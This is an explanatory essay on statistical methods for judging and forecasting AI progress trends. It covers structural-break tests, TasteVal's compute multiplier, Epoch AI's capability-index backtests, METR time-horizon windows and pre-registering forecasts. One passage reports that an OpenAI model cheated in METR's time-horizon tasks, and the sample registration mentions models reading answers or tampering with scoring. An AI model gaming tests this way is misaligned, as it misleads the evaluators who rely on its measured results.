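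In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), the economist Donald Andrews worked out the right comparison for long series. He explains that the usual theory fails because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break. His method compares the largest F with the largest values that a search finds in series without breaks. *Overfitting Explained*, by Cohen and Jensen, makes the same point about modelling software that picks the best of many components. The winner looks significant because the software tests it as if it had been the only candidate.

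| Series | 5% critical value of F, date fixed in advance | 5% critical value of the largest F, date chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Long series | 3.0 | about 5.9 |
| 17 models, 12 candidate dates | 3.8 | at most 8.6 |

The 5.9 is the published value for a model with two parameters when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the series. The 8.6 comes from the cruder Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the 12 dates at 5%/12, or about 0.4%. This correction is valid however strongly the test results at different dates are correlated, but it makes real breaks harder to detect.

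Andrews's corrigendum to that paper (2003) reports that the original critical values for eight-parameter models were too low, so a nominal 5% test with the usual 15% trimming gave false findings 8.4% of the time. The published tables also assume explanatory variables that don't trend, whereas in a chart of AI progress the explanatory variable is time. Simulation is safer for a short series of models. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series without a break, searches each one in the same way, and counts how many produce an F as large as the real one.

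A large F shows that one straight line fits badly, and a sudden change is only one possible reason. Eight yearly scores that double each time, from 1 to 128, lie exactly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, testing for a break before the last three scores gives an F of 38, although the growth rate never changed.

### Records and short series

Charts of AI progress often show only the models that set a new record, so they include scores that are too high by chance and leave out those that are too low. A lucky record also keeps later models that are no worse off the chart, so the series stays flat for a while and then jumps. Several points in a row then fall on the same side of the trend line, but the Chow test assumes that each point's distance from the line is independent of the others.

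Record series can also bend upward because developers release models more often. Suppose all models are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The best of five scores will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten will be 1.54 above it. If the industry moves from one release a quarter to five, the best score each quarter therefore rises by more than a standard deviation on average, even though the models have not improved.

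When a series has few points, the last one or two models can be enough to produce an apparent break. A line fitted to a segment of three models has one degree of freedom left, so it can pass very close to all three by chance. For a series of seven models, F has to reach 9.6 to be significant, even when the analyst fixed the break date in advance. An analyst can check whether a break depends on the newest releases by leaving them out and running the search again.

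### TasteVal and the break of December 2025

Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) used a search of this kind in *TasteVal* and reported it in enough detail to check. Their benchmark measures one part of "research taste", the ability to design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It has eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI model under test describes the experiments it wants, and a second AI agent, the same one for every participant, codes and runs them. Each attempt gets 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and each model makes six attempts per task. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task serves as the baseline.

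Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same runs in two ways. The performance multiplier compares a model's final score with the expert's. The compute multiplier compares the chip time each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.30 and a performance multiplier of 1.14.

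| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date with the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Chance of so large an F without a break | below 0.1% | 12% |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 months after | 14.6 months throughout |

The fitted trend covers 17 of the 20 tested models, those that were at the frontier when they came out. Six came out before the break and 11 from the break onward, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The 17 include GPT-5.4, which scored below GPT-5.2, so the series is not limited to models that set a new record.

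The search over dates does not explain the result for the compute multiplier. The scan tried all 12 release dates that left at least three models on each side. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same scan on 3,000 artificial series without a break to see what it finds by chance. The F of 26.5 is about three times the Bonferroni cutoff of 8.6. By the Akaike criterion, using two lines instead of one improves the fit by about 14 units, against a penalty of 3 for the added parameters.

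The date is less certain. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and let the scan choose a new date each time. It chose 11 December 2025 again in 48% of the samples, the release of GPT-5.4 in 20%, and other nearby releases in most of the rest. Fixing the date would have given a 95% interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months for the new doubling time. They report the wider interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, which comes from choosing the date again in every sample. The earlier doubling time is much less certain, at 6.6 to 54 months, because it is estimated from six models, but the two intervals still don't overlap.

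The change in pace also doesn't depend on the two newest models. Without them, 82% of the samples still showed a significant break, and the median doubling time after the break was 3.0 months.

The choice of metric matters far more than the choice of date. For final scores, searching over dates weakens the evidence from the F of 7.2. If somebody had named 11 December 2025 in advance, the probability of an F that large by chance would have been about 0.8%, assuming normal noise, which would have been strong evidence of a break. After a search over dates, the probability is 12%. The abstract's claim that final scores show "no acceleration" is a little too strong, because the test only failed to establish one, and its best candidate was the same date.

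A difference in the shape of the two scales could explain much of the disagreement. People usually progress quickly at the start of a task and slowly near the end. Suppose an expert's score is 0.3 after 2.5 hours, 0.6 after 5, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model with a final score of 0.3 has a compute multiplier of 2.5/40 and must gain 0.3 to double it. A model with a final score of 0.9 has a multiplier of 20/40 and must gain only 0.1 to double it. As models approach the expert's level, steady gains in final score therefore produce faster and faster gains in the compute multiplier.

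The published results fit this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier about fourfold. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose only 13%, but the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs short, the doubling time after the break lengthened, as expected if the flat end of the curve adds to the apparent pace. But from 10 hours upward it stayed inside the original interval, so this check doesn't remove the acceleration.

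The compute multiplier is still worth measuring. Forecasters of AI research often treat computing power as the scarce resource, and a model that needs half as much of it to reach a given result is useful even if its final score is only slightly higher. But "models now save compute at a much faster rate" is a narrower claim than "models' research taste has started to improve much faster", and only the compute results support the narrower claim.

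The tests compare one straight line with two lines, or with one line that bends at a point. A smooth acceleration would also make the single straight line fit badly, so the large F does not show that anything in particular happened in December 2025. Reasoning settings could also matter, because the newer models ran at higher ones. Jaffe and Sherburn gave nearly every reasoning model the highest setting it offered, and Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 on its low setting and 1.29 on its highest. More than one doubling can therefore come from how long a developer lets a model reason. Users do benefit from this gain, but it may not continue at the same pace, because longer reasoning costs more.

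Eight tasks is also a small sample. Results often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the choice of tasks accounts for most of the uncertainty about any one model. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a second trend against the ECI instead of time, and it also breaks at GPT-5.2. But it uses the same compute multipliers, so it doesn't independently confirm the break.

On these eight tasks, the paper gives good evidence that one steady exponential does not describe the compute multiplier, and that recent models have risen along a much steeper line. That line covers less than ten months and about three doublings, from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5. Checking whether it continues requires results from models that nobody had tested when Jaffe and Sherburn drew it.

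With a doubling time of 3.0 months, the frontier's compute multiplier would be about 9 six months after Opus 5.5, compared with about 3 at the old pace of 14.0 months. Even at 5.0 months, the slow end of the new interval, it would be a little over 5. The interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so a single new model's absolute score could not show which pace is right. Comparing the new model directly with Opus 5.5 on the same tasks would be more precise, since most of the error comes from the tasks and affects both models alike.

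This test is fair only if the break stays at December 2025 and the tasks, the coding agent and the rule for reasoning settings don't change. TasteVal compares recent models with Opus 5.0, and its method for linking one reference model to the next excludes models that score more than three times as high as a reference. A score of 9 would be about seven times that of Opus 5.0, so Jaffe and Sherburn would have to add a stronger reference, preferably before seeing which choice preserves the trend. The final scores need the same follow-up. Their single trend predicts a performance multiplier of about 1.5 after six months, and new models well above that would be the first clear sign that results, as well as compute savings, had begun to improve faster.

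## Testing a trend on data it has not seen

Testing the TasteVal trend requires new models, which will take months to arrive. The supposed speed-up of 2024 is a better case study because developers have released dozens of models since then.

### Hiding the later data

The simplest out-of-sample test is to fit the trend only to models released before a cutoff date and measure how far it misses the later ones. A random split is a weaker test. When Ho and colleagues converted capability scores into time horizons, they fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and used the rest for validation. Most of the validation models therefore had both older and newer neighbours in the fitted set, so their scores could be estimated by interpolation. Forecasting requires extending the trend past the last data point, where errors grow.

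A single cutoff can also be lucky or unlucky. An expanding-window backtest uses many:

1. Fit each candidate curve to the models released before a first cutoff.
2. Predict the scores of models released in, say, the following six months, and record the errors.
3. Add the next model to the fitted set and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average the errors and compare the curves.

The usual measure is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 6 points counts as much as nine errors of 2 points.

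Even a careful backtest is partly in-sample if someone designs it after the outcome is known. The hidden scores are left out of the fit, but knowing them can still influence which curves the analyst chooses. An analyst who has seen progress speed up will include curves that bend upward. One who knows that reasoning models came out in September 2024 may fit a separate line to them, which nobody would have thought of doing in June 2024.

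The scores can also reflect later information because Epoch AI keeps refitting the ECI. A 2024 model's score in a 2026 edition depends partly on benchmark results from 2025 and 2026. Reproducing what a forecaster could have known in 2024 would require a copy of the data saved at that time.

A live forecast avoids both problems because the forecaster publishes a number before the result exists, but testing it means waiting. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Nobody can score that forecast for another two years, and quite different rates of progress would fit within its interval.

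### The claim about 2024 and its backtest

Epoch AI first reported the speed-up using models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a record on the ECI when they came out, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024, where the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a speed-up of about 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1. On METR's time horizons, the speed-up was smaller, at 40%, and began in October 2024.

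Epoch AI used all 17 models to fit the date and both slopes, so the result describes past data. Searching over dates also favours a break even when there is none. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential, which steepens gradually and might have fitted just as well.

The date is odd, because April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release. The requirement that the lines meet may explain this, because it could make a jump in September look like a bend in the spring. In a later edition of the index, Epoch AI fitted reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at about 132.6. That is a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. Two lines that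 have to meet can't show a jump, so the second must start early to reach the higher level. The separately fitted lines, extended backward, cross in February 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran an expanding-window backtest on four metrics. It compared eight curves:

- one straight line;
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models;
- a line with at most one break, at a date chosen from the data;
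- five smooth curves that steepen over time, from a slightly bent line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

| Metric | First cutoff | Most accurate curve over six months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | separate lines |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | separate lines |
| Index of maths benchmarks | September 2024 | separate lines |
| Index built from WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | one straight line |

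Epoch AI calculated errors for the next model and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month error as its main measure beforehand, so it could not pick whichever period made the acceleration look strongest. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

On the first three metrics, the reasoning models' line was roughly two to three times as steep as the other line. The backtest is good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 onward had become a poor forecasting rule, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular alternative, because several steepening curves did nearly as well on individual metrics. Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

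The cutoffs also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because successive windows overlap and the same model can count as a test case several times. The backtest can show that the faster trend continued once it had started, but not that anyone could have predicted the start, because no forecaster could have fitted a line to reasoning models before a few of them existed. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend as of the beginning of September 2024, their forecast for the following year was too low.

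They call the shortfall slight, but a simple calculation makes it look larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. At 8 points a year, the frontier would have reached 139 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

The WeirdML V2 result is hard to interpret. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their recent training on that kind of work, so progress there may really have stayed steady. But the benchmark covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test had little chance of detecting a change. The three metrics on which progress did speed up rely heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results.

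### Three doubling times from one set of results

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the length of task that models can complete, all from the same set of measurements. The doubling time is 196 days using every model since 2019, 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using models since 2024.

If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, all three windows would give about the same answer apart from noise. They differ because growth was slower in the earlier years, which the longer windows include. If the pace really changed, the short window comes closest to the recent pace, but it contains fewer models, so one unusually good release at the end changes its estimate more. The size of the speed-up also depends on the fit. METR's original study suggested that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four, a speed-up of 75%, while Epoch AI's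 fit of two joined lines gave 40%.

The choice greatly affects a forecast. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Forecast for late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 6.5 hours | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 7.4 hours | 34 hours |
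| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 8.8 hours | 86 hours |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and METR's estimate for it was about 12 hours. The forecast from the shortest window came closest, but all three were too low. One model can't show which window forecasts best, since the three forecasts differ by little more than two hours and METR's estimates at this length are far less precise than that. By late November the forecasts differ almost fivefold, so results from that period could show which is most accurate, provided METR has enough tasks that take people several days.

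A forecaster should state the window along with the doubling time. "Doubling every 89 days" means one straight line fits the logarithm of the horizon from 2024 on. Someone who chose 2024 because the chart seemed to bend there chose the window after seeing the data.

### The two slopes in 2026

The slopes of 8 and 15 points a year came from models released by December 2025, so they can be tested on every later model. The table extends both slopes from GPT-5.2 Pro to each later model that set a new record. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, and it scores 155.1 in Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026.

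| Record model | Release date | At 8 points a year | At 15 points a year | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.3 | 157.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 156.9 | 158.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 158.0 | 160.5 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 159.0 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 160.9 | 166.0 | 166 |

Lee reports the score for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Over the five models, the root mean square error is 3.3 points for the slower pace and 0.7 for the faster one. Data from February alone would have favoured the slower pace, but the two forecasts were then only a point apart, well within the error of a single score.

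Changes between editions don't alter this result. One edition put GPT-5.2 Pro at 154.7, which lowers the September forecasts to 160.5 and 165.6, and another put GPT-6 Astra at 167. The forecast from the faster pace still misses by less than two points, and the one from the slower pace by at least five. Re-estimation would matter much more for a claim that depended on a difference of one or two points.

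Starting a projection from one model is risky because its record score may be partly luck. Fitting a line to all nine record-setting reasoning models up to December 2025 avoids this problem. The line rises about 13 points a year and predicts 163.8 for GPT-6 Astra, which is about two points too low but much closer than the prediction from the old pace.

Epoch AI also published what was, in effect, a live forecast. Using data from 1 September, before GPT-6 Astra came out, it extended its reasoning line of 14 points a year and drew a 90% prediction interval around it. The interval allows for errors in the benchmark scores and the slope, and for the scatter of models around the line. The forecast for 3 September was 165.3, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score was within a point of the middle or a little above it, depending on the edition. At the old pace, the score would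 have been below the interval.

The forecast did less well in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 9 November as the release date of Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts both models at the top of the ECI. The frontier score is now about 174. Epoch AI's interval for 9 November ran from 164.4 to 173.9, and growth of 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro gives 168.7 for that date. This faster pace therefore missed by about five points, as much as the slower pace did in September.

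This could be the start of another speed-up, but there are more ordinary explanations. The interval applies to the next record-setting model, but several models have had a chance to beat it since September, and the best of several scores will exceed such an interval more often than a single score would. Re-estimation may also account for part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the edition used for the forecast and 162 in Lee's figures, although the model had not changed. The claim that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025 needs a separate test.

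### A forecast of a plateau

In a February 2026 paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged the view that the time horizons in METR's chart are growing exponentially. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons and found that growth had already passed its inflection point, after which it slows toward a ceiling. They offered the curve mainly to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a rigorous forecast of their own.

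An S-curve is a reasonable rival, since few things grow exponentially for ever. The standard form for the horizon H at time t is

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the inflection point. Long before t₀ the curve is almost exactly exponential. A higher ceiling with a later inflection point then fits the data about as well as a lower ceiling with an earlier one, so the early data can't show where growth will stop. The estimate of the ceiling depends on whether the last few points appear to bend, and those points are noisy.

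The claim that the inflection point has passed is easier to test, because the curve reaches half its ceiling there. If growth had passed that point by late November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of about 5 hours, the ceiling could be no more than about 10 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but its uncertainty range includes values below 10, so this result alone doesn't rule the curve out.

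The ECI is also evidence against a plateau. Its frontier rose by about 10 points between February and September 2026. If 5 points still correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would have doubled about twice in those seven months. This evidence is indirect, since the relation between ECI points and the time horizon may have changed, but neither series shows signs of levelling off.

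These results count against an inflection point before December 2025, but not against S-curves in general, because anyone can fit a new one to the longer series with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. Forecasters who raise the ceiling after every new record are no longer making predictions. Exponential forecasters should meet the same standard by stating in advance what result would show a slowdown.

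Epoch AI's backtest could not fairly test this rival, because none of its eight curves approaches a ceiling. Epoch AI restricted the smooth curves so that they could only steepen. The separate lines and the line with one break could have shown slower growth, but not a plateau that forms gradually.

### How soon a change of pace would show

A change in pace can't be detected immediately, because the old and new trends start from the same point. If the pace nearly doubles, from 8 to 15 points a year, the trends separate by 7 points a year. Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI's prediction interval reached about 4 points above its trend line. With that much uncertainty, a model exactly on the faster trend would not score above the slower trend's interval until nearly seven months after the change. Scores from several models can reveal the change sooner, because their errors partly cancel out.

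To measure the delay, Ho and colleagues simulated a series of models whose true capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast. They generated noisy benchmark scores for these models and estimated capability from the scores alone. They then fitted two lines to the estimates, with the break at the date that gave the best fit, and counted an acceleration as detected once the ratio of the slopes crossed a set threshold.

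With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, which surprised the researchers.

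The method pays for its speed in false alarms. In simulated series with no acceleration at all, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that pace has doubled, and the method always notices when it has. An alarm then raises the probability only to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23%.

More than three quarters of such alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, which seems right.

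The method would also have missed the real change in the historical scores, because the break it found in April 2024 had a slope ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2. A threshold of 1.9 would have caught it, but anyone who lowers the threshold for that reason is fitting it to the one event they wanted to catch, and will get more false alarms.

Two to three months is probably optimistic for real data. Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every 53 days. An analyst who waits two or three months will often have only one or two new records.

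### Extrapolating benchmark scores

Researchers have also tried to predict scores on one benchmark directly from training compute, release dates and results on easier tests, with mixed success.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 existing models, whereas earlier work had trained new ones. They assumed that a few underlying abilities account for most benchmark scores, and that each model family turns compute into those abilities at its own rate. They estimated the abilities from standard tests, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those abilities to scores on a harder task.

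Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the results of stronger ones well, including GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. Ruan and colleagues also pre-registered predictions for later models. But their method needs the new model's scores on simpler tests or its training compute. It predicts how good a model will be at one thing given how good it is at others, but not when such a model will exist.

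Forecasting by date requires another step. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods by backtesting them on 38 models. For their own forecast, they predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, are based on people's choices between two models' answers.

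"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that agents with little special engineering would solve 54%. It noted that both figures might be too low because its method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best results at the time, while a deliberately minimal agent running the same model solved about 74%. The forecast for the best agents was a little high, and the forecast for simple agents was about 20 points low. Better models had made much of the special engineering unnecessary, which could not be predicted from a curve fitted to older agents.

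In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked for failures more systematically by re-examining published results on 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved predictably as training loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and then fell, or were too noisy to show a trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could make a predictable task unpredictable.

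The 39% comes from a particular collection of mostly small models, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. It does show how selection can make extrapolation look better than it is. A forecaster who publishes results only for tasks with smooth curves will seem to have a reliable method, but a new task may not have a smooth curve.

This is less of a problem for an index of many benchmarks, because odd behaviour on one benchmark has little effect on the total. Ho and colleagues found that their combined score predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. The combined score had an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench both had an R² below zero, which means their predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. However,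 the combined score gives less information about any particular task.

### What a confirmed slope leaves open

The results of 2026 make it very unlikely that the faster ECI trend was only noise in the data that first suggested it. They don't show whether people can use models for much longer pieces of work, and a forecast about that could fail even if the ECI forecast it is based on comes true. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and practice is widening. He says that the length of the research tasks OpenAI's models complete inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. However, his argument uses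 little or no data from Anthropic, and one company's internal work is a narrow sample.

Later scores are even less useful for identifying the cause. Within a few months in 2024, developers trained models more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, had them write out their reasoning, and let them use more computing power per question. We would expect a steeper line after 2024 whichever change was responsible, so seeing that line continue doesn't favour any of these explanations.

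Breaking the frontier down by developer provides more evidence. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the break that year came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models, on this account, showed no comparable change until late 2025. Epoch AI's scores largely fit this argument. OpenAI's best score rose by about 2 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024, and by about 15 a year between o1-mini and GPT-5.2 Pro. Anthropic's rose by about 11 a year from July 2023 to October 2024 and by about 14 a year over the following 13 months. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last model of each period.

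Developers also adopted reasoning training at different times. If this training caused the jump in level, each developer's scores should jump when its own first reasoning model appears.

| Developer | Earlier model | First reasoning model in the data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024: 129.1 | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
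| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 141.8 | 7.5 |

Three of the four companies gained 6 points or more. DeepSeek's gain is the strongest evidence, because it built R1 on the same base model as V3 and released it less than a month later. Anthropic's is weaker evidence, since four months of progress at its earlier pace would account for about half the gain. Google gained less than 6 points, although the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash is very uncertain and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained another 8 points by the end of March. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that reasoning training raised the level of the scores.

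It is much weaker evidence about the slope. A one-off improvement would lift the line once and leave it rising at the old rate, but progress stayed faster for at least two years after the jump. Developers may have kept adding reinforcement learning, spent more on computing power, or found other improvements that would have come anyway. Frontier models that don't reason are the obvious comparison, but Epoch AI's line for them ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Separating these explanations would require a series of models that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they received.

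## Fixing the prediction before the result

Epoch AI's forecast for 3 September was a fair test because it fixed the index, the date and the interval before GPT-6 Astra came out. Pre-registration makes this routine by putting all such choices on a dated record. Without it, many forecasts that look precise turn out to be too vague to score.

### One model, several scores

Suppose someone had predicted in early 2026 that a model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. In September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model scored 62.7%, about 27 points below the predicted minimum. In a second harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI,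 it scored 99.9%, which would have made the prediction correct.

Both scores are valid. The one from the standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and the other shows what the model can do with software built to suit it. The forecaster has to choose which score the prediction is about before both are out, because the choice can't be impartial after that.

Scoring rules can matter even more than harnesses. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A cheated run could count as a failure because the model didn't do the work, count as a success because it passed the test, or be left out. A forecaster who had predicted a horizon of at least 100 hours would have been right on only one of the three estimates. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest,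 and even at METR's fastest measured pace, a doubling every 89 days, the horizon would take more than a year to grow that much.

### What to write down

A registration has to fix the five parts of the claim, as well as the test version, the harness, the rule for handling cheating, the exclusions, the judge, and the result that would count as failure.

A loosely named indicator gives the forecaster several chances to be right. The annual State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard", and gave two examples. The prediction counts as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026. According to the grading notes, this was a lead on one task, not overall supremacy. But the more leaderboards there are, the more likely a Chinese model is to top at least one. For the same reason,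 a forecast about the ECI should specify which edition counts, or that the first score Epoch AI publishes for a model is final.

Wrong predictions are harder to identify when the predicted outcome is vague. The review *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" within a year as mostly false, but adds that the uneven abilities of AI systems make it hard to evaluate. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025. The review grades that forecast "False", with no caveat.

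The prediction window needs a deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence, since test results often appear weeks after a model's release. Exclusions cover cases such as unreleased models and faulty questions. The judge should be someone other than the forecaster and needs a rule for events that may have happened without leaving a public record.

### Registering in two steps

A forecaster can't sensibly fix everything at the start, because choosing a good curve or model takes some trial and error. Hofman and colleagues therefore use two forms. Researchers fill in the first before they train any model. It asks for:

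- the research question;
- the outcome, and how they will measure it;
- the input variables;
- how they will divide the data into training and test sets;
- any filtering or transformation of the data;
- the measure of success;
- the simpler methods they will compare their own with.

Researchers may look at the data first, for example to find missing values, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. They can then train and adjust models as much as they like on the training data. Before opening the test data, they fill in the second form, which records the final method and its settings, any earlier access to the test data, planned secondary analyses, and all changes since the first form.

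The same steps work for a forecast of AI progress. In the first form, the forecaster would fix the index, the harness and the size of error that counts as a miss. The forecaster could then compare several curves on past scores, as Epoch AI did in its backtest, and enter the best one in the second form before the next model's score appears. The question about earlier access is especially useful because anyone who follows AI has already seen most of the past scores.

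Hofman and colleagues have only slight evidence that the forms change results. They watched six doctoral students spend 90 minutes each predicting depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey, with 12 measures of depression to choose from. They had to remind several students to commit to a variable or a data transformation. They think some would otherwise have tried two versions of the problem and kept the one that worked better. One student had registered a way of filling in missing answers and later preferred another, but kept to the plan.

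The researchers also asked the students what they would do if the test result disappointed them. Three of the six described steps that would inflate the final score, such as changing the model's settings and trying the test data again. They gave these answers after an explanation of why the test data should be used only once.

The study had no control group, and the last question was hypothetical, so it can't show that registered results hold up better. It does show that the temptation is real and that the forms make people notice choices they would otherwise have overlooked. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, calls the procedure "still an honor system" in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* and warns against treating it as a mark of good science.

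### A sample registration

The table registers an invented claim about the 200 software-repair tasks from the first section. The claim originally predicted a fall in job postings, which could happen only once. This version tracks eight developers instead, so it produces several results within a year.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and place | 1 December 2026, on a public registry that stamps the date |
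| Claim | Developers whose models reach the level by 30 June 2027 are more likely than the others to achieve the outcome by 31 December 2027 |
| Cases | Eight named developers, minus any that achieve the outcome by 30 June |
| Indicator | Share solved of the 200 tasks, version 1.2, one attempt per task, averaged over three full runs |
| Harness | Version 3.0 of a named public harness, highest reasoning setting, at most $20 per task; scores from developers' own harnesses don't count |
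| Cheating | A run in which the model reads the answers or tampers with the scoring counts as a failure; the judge also publishes the score without such runs |
| Level | At least 90.0%, with no rounding up |
| Outcome | A model from the same developer completes at least 20 of 40 long programming projects, which the judge keeps private, under the same harness and cheating rules |
| Forecast | 60% for each developer that reaches the level, 20% for each of the others |
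| Reference forecast | 40% for every developer |
| Exclusions | Models that the public can't use, and tasks that the judge finds faulty by 31 March 2027 |
| Judge | A named testing organisation with no financial ties to the forecaster or the developers; verdict by 31 January 2028 |
| Success and failure | The claim succeeds if the share of developers achieving the outcome is at least 50 percentage points higher in the group that reached the level; otherwise it fails |
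| No result | Fewer than three developers in either group, or a leak of the answers before 30 June; the judge publishes this verdict too |
| Already seen | All repair-task scores up to 30 November 2026, none above 80%; no scores on the long projects |
| Secondary analysis | Divide the same developers by their ECI scores on 30 June and repeat the comparison |

The secondary analysis is included because leading developers tend to do well on every test. If the ECI separates the successful developers from the rest equally well, the 90% threshold on the repair tasks has no special predictive value.

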